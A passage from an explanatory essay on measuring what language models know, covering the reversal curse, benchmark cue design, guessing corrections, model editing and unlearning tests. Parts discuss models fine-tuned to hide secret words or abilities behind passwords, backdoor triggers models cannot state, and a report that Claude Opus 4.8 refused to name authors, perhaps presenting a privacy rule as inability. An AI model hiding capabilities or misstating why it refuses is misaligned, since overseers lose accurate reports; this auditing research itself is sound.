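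An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results from internal methods on the Taboo models. Those models had trained on almost nothing but the guessing game, and this training left traces of the secret word throughout their internal states. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of the advantage disappeared. Any test on artificially trained models may have the same problem, because the training can make the secret unrealistically easy to find.

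The Taboo model is the closest of the three to a naming question, since the auditor had to produce one word with no options to choose from. It closely resembles a model with a naming gap because it gives good hints for "gold" but doesn't produce the word. An ordinary naming gap occurs because training never built a strong path from the description to the name, whereas the Taboo model's fine-tuning lowered the probability of a particular English word that the model was already using to choose its hints. Success improved notably when the researchers combined the sentence openings with a request for the word in another language, which suggests that the training had suppressed the English word more than the idea.

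The same remedy can work on both kinds of model. First-Token Cueing also starts the answer for the model, and it corrected many errors in models that hadn't been trained to hide anything. A name that appears after such a start was probably in the weights, but this doesn't show why the model hadn't given it before. Comparing the model with its version from before fine-tuning is more informative. If the earlier version names the entity when asked and the later one doesn't, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

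These secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, and each audit relied on a single response from the model. A longer conversation might have uncovered them without any special method. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies a more realistic case, Chinese models whose censorship was not created for the experiment.

### Triggers that a model can't report

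A model may also fail to report a fact about itself, though fine-tuned models can sometimes describe habits that nobody described to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking, a result cited in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Some models in the study had learned to behave differently when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They could report that they had a conditional behaviour, but by default they couldn't state the trigger.

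Betley and colleagues connect this to the reversal curse. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) summarises the argument that training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, while a question about the trigger requires the reverse. The explanation is plausible, particularly because fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the model's reply. If this was the case here, the model never had to predict the trigger, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reverse recall fails completely under that condition.

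*From Poisoned to Aware* reports that adding reversed examples to the training worked only in restricted cases, whereas with a different training procedure, models abruptly began to describe their triggers accurately. If a model denies having a trigger, an auditor should therefore not assume that the model is lying or that there is no trigger.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

The authorship tests on Claude Opus 4.7 led to a dispute of this kind. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the end of May 2026, several people who had tested 4.7 on their own writing tried the new model. One writer whom 4.7 had often named reported that 4.8 refused far more often and never guessed the right name. Another needed four rounds of persuasion to get any guesses from 4.8, and the first 20 names didn't include theirs, though 4.7 had succeeded with the same prompt and effort setting. But 4.8 had earlier identified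 this second writer from 500 words of an unpublished post. The reason given in 4.8's refusals was reportedly inability, not a privacy rule. These reports are anecdotal, cover few passages and include hardly any counts.

Users suggested several explanations:

- **Privacy training.** Anthropic may have trained 4.8 not to identify people. This would explain the refusals, but not the wrong names, unless the model was also hiding what it knew.
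- **Stricter abstention.** Training against unfounded claims could make a model decline whenever its confidence is low. This fits the claims of inability. It doesn't explain why the right name was missing from a list of 20.
- **Lost ability.** A change in the training data or in later training may have weakened the link from prose to names. Combined with some caution about guessing, this would produce both the wrong names and the refusals. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the announcement of the model, reports improvements across benchmarks, but a model can improve on those and still get worse at recognising minor writers.
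- **Different conditions.** Anthropic gave users of its website control over the model's effort on the day it released 4.8. Effort can matter a great deal for little-known writers. On Reddit accounts that Opus 5.5 rated as a little familiar, Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 11% at the lowest setting to 34% at the highest.

Selection probably also exaggerated the contrast. People published their results with 4.7 because the successes were startling, while others who tried the same thing had much less success. Retesting the people who got lucky would tend to produce worse results even if the model hadn't changed.

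A lasting ban on naming authors is unlikely, given how Anthropic's later models behave. In Desai and colleagues' API tests, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 refused less than 2% of the time, and Opus 5.5 named the writers of 49% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. These results don't show what happened in 4.8, which could have had a temporary rule or a temporary weakness.

Outsiders could have narrowed the possibilities by giving both models the same passages many times at the same effort, with and without the author's stated consent, and then asking them to choose the author from a list of similar writers. If 4.8 chose as well as 4.7 but named fewer authors without the list, the knowledge would still be there. Even then, a privacy rule that the model described as inability could look the same as ordinary caution, and distinguishing them would probably require Anthropic's training records or access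 to the weights.

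## What an evaluation with one kind of cue can show

Suppose a model names the band that first played at the Boardwalk, and the question didn't give the name away. That is evidence that its weights connect the club to the band. If the model fails, the tester learns much less, because another question might have produced the name. Success under a fair cue is evidence of knowledge, while failure under a single cue gives only a lower bound: the model knows at least what it produced. (A cue is fair if somebody who didn't know the fact couldn't use it to work out the answer.)

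Jiang, Xu and colleagues made this argument early, about BERT, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019). They used LAMA, a benchmark that turns each fact into a sentence with a gap for the model to fill. BERT's top prediction for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel. When the researchers moved the gap and changed the verb, as in "___ released the DirectX", its top prediction was Microsoft, which is correct.

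LAMA had one hand-written sentence for each of 41 relations. Jiang and colleagues collected about 40 alternatives per relation, some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both entities and some by translating the original into German and back. The second column of the table gives the share of facts that the smaller BERT model completed correctly. The third gives the same share with each distinct answer weighted equally, so a model can't score well by repeating a common one.

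| Way of asking | Facts completed correctly | Counting each answer equally |
|---|---|---|
| No model: always give the relation's commonest answer | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| Hand-written sentence | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Best single wording | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Weighted combination of wordings | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Right under at least one wording | 52.6% | 38.0% |

The first row shows why fairness matters. For the relation "native language", more than half of the answers are French, so "French" is a good guess about anyone on the list. The third row suggests that some of the improvement from better wording came from guessing common answers, because the gain disappears when each answer counts equally. Combining wordings helped on both measures, which is better evidence that the hand-written sentences had missed things BERT knew.

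All of these wordings gave the subject and asked for the object. Jiang and colleagues note that one could also give the object and ask for the subject, but they leave this to future work. They raised the lower bound a good deal without trying the questions that the reversal curse makes hard.

### The cues in familiar benchmarks

*PopQA*, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), consists entirely of property questions. It has about 14,000 of them, on entities of widely varying popularity. Each question was generated by inserting the subject's name into one of 16 templates, such as one that asks for the author of a given book. The answer is often a name too, but no question gives an author and asks for the book.

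This matters for its best-known finding, that models do badly on obscure entities. GPT-3 correctly answered 35% of all the questions but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. A question's popularity is the number of Wikipedia page views for the entity it names, so the finding shows that GPT-3 does badly when it is given an obscure name. It doesn't show how well GPT-3 could produce an obscure name as the answer.

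*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) mixes naming questions with property questions in a collection of about 95,000 that quiz enthusiasts had written for other people. "Name the Greek mythological hero who killed the gorgon Medusa" is a naming question. "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" is a property question about the battle, although its answer, Egypt, is the title of a Wikipedia article, as were almost 93% of the answers in a sample of 200. Joshi and colleagues sorted questions by type of answer and by the reasoning required, not by cue, so a model's score doesn't show which kind of question it is good at.

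SimpleQA has the same problem. It includes property questions, such as the one about the year a researcher received an honour, but the overall score doesn't separate them from questions that describe an entity and ask for its name.

A more recent benchmark, *BeQu*, has no fixed questions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object that a benchmark can only find the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. *BeQu* gives a model an entity's name and asks it to list everything it knows about the entity in short statements. Another model then checks the statements against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the statements that these texts support. Recall, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject, is the share of the facts in the texts that the first model stated.

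Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 had the best balance, with a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 26.4%. No model's recall exceeded 35%. It would be a mistake to conclude that models don't know the other 65%, because much depended on how willing they were to write things down:

- The instructions suggested as few as five or ten facts for lesser-known subjects and told the model not to be wordy. Asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists raised its recall from 20.7% to 27.4%.
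- More thinking raised the recall of Claude Opus 4.6 from 17.2% to 30.6%. At the lowest setting it returned nothing at all for 90 of 500 entities, and at the highest for 15.
- GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was deliberately abstaining on people.

The third point is hard to settle from the lists alone, since the model had instructions to return an empty list for any subject it didn't know. A few multiple-choice questions about those 32 people would have helped. Because BeQu always supplies the name, even a perfect score would not show whether a model could find the name from the facts.

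### A thousand facts, asked both ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of cue can matter. A tester writes one property question and one naming question about each of 1,000 facts. The model answers 800 of the property questions and 500 of the naming questions correctly. For 450 of the facts, it answers both questions correctly.

| | Naming question right | Naming question wrong | Total |
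|---|---|---|---|
| Property question right | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Property question wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model has shown some knowledge of 800 + 500 − 450 = 850 facts. A tester who asked only the property questions would have missed 50 of these, or 6%. A tester who asked only the naming questions would have missed 350, or 41%, and might have reported that the model lacked knowledge of half the facts.

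The 450 in the top left corner is essential because the two totals alone would leave the overlap anywhere from 300 to 500 facts, and the number known anywhere from 800 to 1,000. Two benchmarks that use different facts can't measure this overlap, so comparing a model's PopQA score with its TriviaQA score provides almost no evidence about elicitation gaps.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many facts both questions missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, catching a second batch, and counting how many already carry a mark. The same arithmetic gives 800 × 500 ÷ 450, or about 889 known facts, of which both questions missed 39. This assumes that success on one question doesn't make success on the other more likely. In practice, a fact that is hard to elicit with one question is probably harder to elicit with the other too,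 so the real number of missed facts would tend to be higher.

### Lucky guesses

Counting a fact as known if the model gets either question right gives the model two chances to guess. If the model has a 10% chance of guessing any answer it doesn't know, and its guesses are independent, then 19% of the unknown facts will look known with two questions, and more than 98% will with 40. The bottom row of the BERT table is subject to the same problem.

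For multiple-choice questions there is a standard correction. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate c, its accuracy a will be k + (1 − k)c. Rearranging gives:

k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

*CLADE* (2026) applies this formula to a small Qwen model that had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model was right 25.1% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, so the formula gives an estimate of (0.251 − 0.200) ÷ 0.800, or about 6.4%, for the model's knowledge of these facts.

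The correction treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that knew none of the answers but could always rule out two of the five diseases would be right a third of the time by guessing among the other three, and the formula would give almost 17% as the share of answers the model knew.

Open questions have no fixed guessing rate, so the tester has to measure one with *control facts*, which the model can't know. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) uses invented people, including 1,000 names from a fantasy game and 200 made-up names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese. If a model answers that a non-existent person with a Korean name was born in Seoul, its correct answer about a real person from Seoul is weak evidence of recall. For naming questions, a tester could similarly invent several Manchester clubs, ask which famous band first played at each, and count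 how often the model answers Oasis.

Repeated sampling makes a high score from random guessing unlikely, but only control facts reveal a consistent bias. If a model guesses at random and is right 10% of the time, the chance of six or more right answers in eight attempts is about two in 100,000. A model that answers "Seoul" for every Korean name, however, will be right all eight times whenever the person comes from Seoul.

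Suppose that control facts in the 1,000-fact example showed a guessing rate of 10% for property questions and 2% for naming questions. The model would fail both kinds of question about a fact it doesn't know with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882. It failed both for the 150 facts in the bottom right corner, so there must be about 150 ÷ 0.882 = 170 unknown facts, which leaves 830 known facts instead of 850. Correcting the other totals with the formula gives 778 for property questions and 490 for naming questions, so property questions alone still miss about 6% of the known facts and naming questions alone miss 41%. Guessing at these rates would hardly change the conclusion, though it easily could if the tester asked dozens of questions about each fact and counted any correct answer as a success.

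### A test with several cues

A test meant to find out what a model knows, and not merely how it does on one kind of question, could go through these steps:

1. Choose facts with one right answer in each direction. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, sort relations by this property. "The iPhone is developed by ___" has one answer, but "Kafka has written ___" has many, so they replace the second kind of question with a yes/no version. Open questions in both directions need a relation like "capital of", where each side determines the other. There aren't many of those, and they tend to involve famous entities. The alternative is to add clues to a description until only one entity fits, as quiz writers do. One TriviaQA question describes a president of the Mormons who organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue is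 enough by itself, so a right answer doesn't show that the model links the other two to Brigham Young.

2. Write a property question and a naming question about every fact. Where the order of the training text is known or can be guessed, record which of the two is the reverse question.

3. Vary the wording, and settle on the wordings before seeing any answers. The rule for combining them depends on the purpose. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studies whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, so it needs facts that they can produce reliably, and it keeps a question only if the model gets both the original and an independent paraphrase right. That would be too strict for a tester who wants to know whether the model has any trace of the fact. The paper also shows why somebody should read the questions. Other models had written much of the material, and after two of the researchers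 audited 690 items, only 457 remained.

4. Add a recognition test with plausible wrong options, and correct the score for guessing.

5. Sample each answer several times, and put the control facts through the same procedure.

6. Count refusals and empty answers separately from wrong ones, since a model may decline to give a name that it knows.

7. Analyse the results fact by fact, as in the table above, instead of comparing averages. WikiProfile, the benchmark behind Calderon and colleagues' results, sorts each fact by the whole set of answers about it.

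The order matters mostly for the first three steps. A naming question with five correct answers will make the model look ignorant, and no amount of sampling later will fix that.

### Facts that someone has edited

Researchers edit a model's facts to replace wrong or outdated answers, but they test their methods with false facts because the model can't have learned those beforehand. For example, they might edit in the claim that Paris is the capital of England, then ask "Paris is the capital of which country?" in several wordings. If the model answers "England", they count the edit as a success.

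For the BAKE benchmark, Xu and colleagues added the question "What is the capital of England?", which the edited model should answer with "Paris". They tried nine editing methods, and the table shows two of them on Llama-3 8B. AlphaEdit changes the model's weights, while IKE only adds the new fact and some worked examples to the prompt.

| Question | AlphaEdit | IKE |
|---|---|---|
| In the direction of the edit | 98.45% | 97.99% |
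| Reverse, open question | 0.88% | 51.78% |
| Reverse, yes or no | 30.24% | 76.83% |

A tester who asked only the first kind of question would judge the two methods equally good. Someone who asked the AlphaEdit model for the capital of England would almost never get an answer that mentions Paris.

Part of the failure could come from competition with the old answer. The researchers kept only edits where the original model already gave the old answer to the reverse question. It knew that London was the capital of England, for example, and the edit didn't target that fact. Competition probably explains most of IKE's failures, because the model usually fell back on the old answer even though the new fact was in its prompt. It doesn't fully explain the results of the methods that change weights. When Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the new reverse answer, most of these methods had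 left it unchanged or even reduced it, so they had given the model no new tendency to say Paris that London could have been masking.

The yes/no scores are harder to interpret. The right answer after an edit was always "yes", so a method that made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question would have scored well. Asking whether the capital of England is Madrid would have been a useful control. Even if the scores reflect no such bias, 30% is a weak result for a fact that the model states 98% of the time when prompted in the other direction.

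AlphaEdit changed what the model says about Paris, as its designers intended, but it did not give the model a new fact about Paris and England that it can use wherever the fact is relevant.

### Facts that someone has removed

Testing with only one kind of cue is a bigger problem for *unlearning*, which means removing a fact from a model, because the claim is that the fact is no longer there. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested unlearning on real facts from Wikidata that the models could answer questions about beforehand. They trained each model to stop answering one direct question per fact. Then they asked the direct question again, along with paraphrases, "multi-hop" questions that reach the answer through other facts, and inverse questions that give the old answer and ask for the subject.

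The table shows the share of the right answer's words that appeared in Mistral-7B's response in the right order. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the right answer less probable. NPO does the same in a more controlled way. NEDS, the researchers' own method, also trains the model to keep neighbouring facts.

| Question | Before removal | Gradient ascent | NPO | NEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
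| Direct | 74.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Paraphrased | 74.3% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Multi-hop | 41.8% | 22.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Inverse | 63.6% | 67.8% | 27.0% | 43.8% |

After gradient ascent, the model seems to have lost the facts when tested with direct questions and paraphrases, but it answers inverse questions as well as before. The small rise in its inverse score, from 63.6% to 67.8%, probably means little, because scores on unrelated questions also rose. NEDS passes the first three tests almost perfectly, but the model still produces more than two-fifths of the inverse answer.

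As with the reversal curse, the training worked in only one direction. It made "the Nobel Prize" less probable after a question about Einstein, but didn't make "Einstein" less probable after a question about the prize. Paraphrases of the original question can't reveal this problem, because they also mention Einstein and have the prize as the answer.

Other researchers have varied the form of the question more than its direction. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests removed knowledge with four formats, including fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. *Cascade* (2026) tests each fact with five kinds of prompt, including paraphrases and prompts that give partial clues from the original question. Because the answer stays the same, differences between the scores reflect the cue. The paper then averages the five success rates. The average is a reasonable summary of robustness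 but a poor one for a claim of removal, because it hides cases where the model can still produce the fact under one of the five cues, which means the fact has not been removed.

A very low score can also be misleading. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that low accuracy on multiple-choice questions about removed facts measures whether the answer is suppressed, not whether the information is gone. A score well below chance may mean that the model retains the answers and avoids them, so the sensible target is the score of a comparison model trained without the facts. The paper acknowledges that this target is also imperfect, because the remaining training data may contain related information.

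Refusals cause a similar problem. After Llama-3 8B was treated with a method that Dahal and colleagues label ICU, its responses to direct questions contained no part of the answers. But the model was refusing 71.5% of the time, and on unrelated questions the share of the answer it gave had fallen from 72.8% to 27.3%, so it had apparently learned to say very little on any subject.

Retraining can bring back facts that no question elicits. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports cases where accuracy collapsed after unlearning and then fully recovered with a little more training. If the extra training data contains the removed facts, recovery alone isn't surprising. But if the model regained them faster than a model learning them for the first time, that would be evidence that it had retained them.

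### When one cue is enough

For many purposes, this effort is unnecessary. Someone who wants the title of a half-remembered novel has only a description, so they will ask a naming question. If the model in the 1,000-fact example answers half of such questions correctly, half is the right figure to give that person. The model has shown some knowledge of 850 facts, but that doesn't help them, because they would need the title to ask the question the model can answer.

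Giordano and Razniewski take a related view and measure a model's stated knowledge, which is what people actually get from it. A combined score over many cues would apply only to someone who tries every wording and can tell which answer is right, and no user does this.

This is a good argument for testing with the cue that users will have, but a weaker one for testing with whichever single cue a benchmark uses. PopQA's templates, for example, are a poor guide to how well a model will identify novels that users half remember. A single cue also may not rank models correctly. On Jiang and colleagues' hand-written sentences, ERNIE led its rival BERT by one percentage point, and with better wordings its lead grew to 4.2 points.

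Claims that a model lacks certain knowledge are different, because they cover every question that anyone might ask. Examples are claims that a model no longer holds a person's medical history, or that it never learned how to make a dangerous substance. The people to worry about in these cases are also the most likely to rephrase the question, reverse it or give the model a list of possible answers. A correct answer to a single cue refutes such a claim, unless it was a lucky guess, but failure under a single cue does little to support it.

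Tests for hazardous knowledge often use one fixed set of questions, and a low score on them, like a low score on naming questions, may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide abilities behind a password. They found that prompting could uncover these abilities in multiple-choice tests, but that on a coding task, only fine-tuning uncovered them in one type of model. A high score on a multiple-choice test might also overstate what the model could tell somebody who didn't have the list of answers, because recognising a correct step in a list is easier than producing it.

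No number of cues can prove that a fact is absent, so the tester has to decide when a set of cues is good enough. Probably the best way to judge this is to try the cues on a model that certainly holds the facts, such as the same model before the facts were removed. If the cues recover 95% of the facts before removal and almost none afterwards, that is some evidence that the facts are gone, though the removal may only have stopped those particular cues from working. If they recover just 50% beforehand, finding nothing afterwards is little evidence about the other half.
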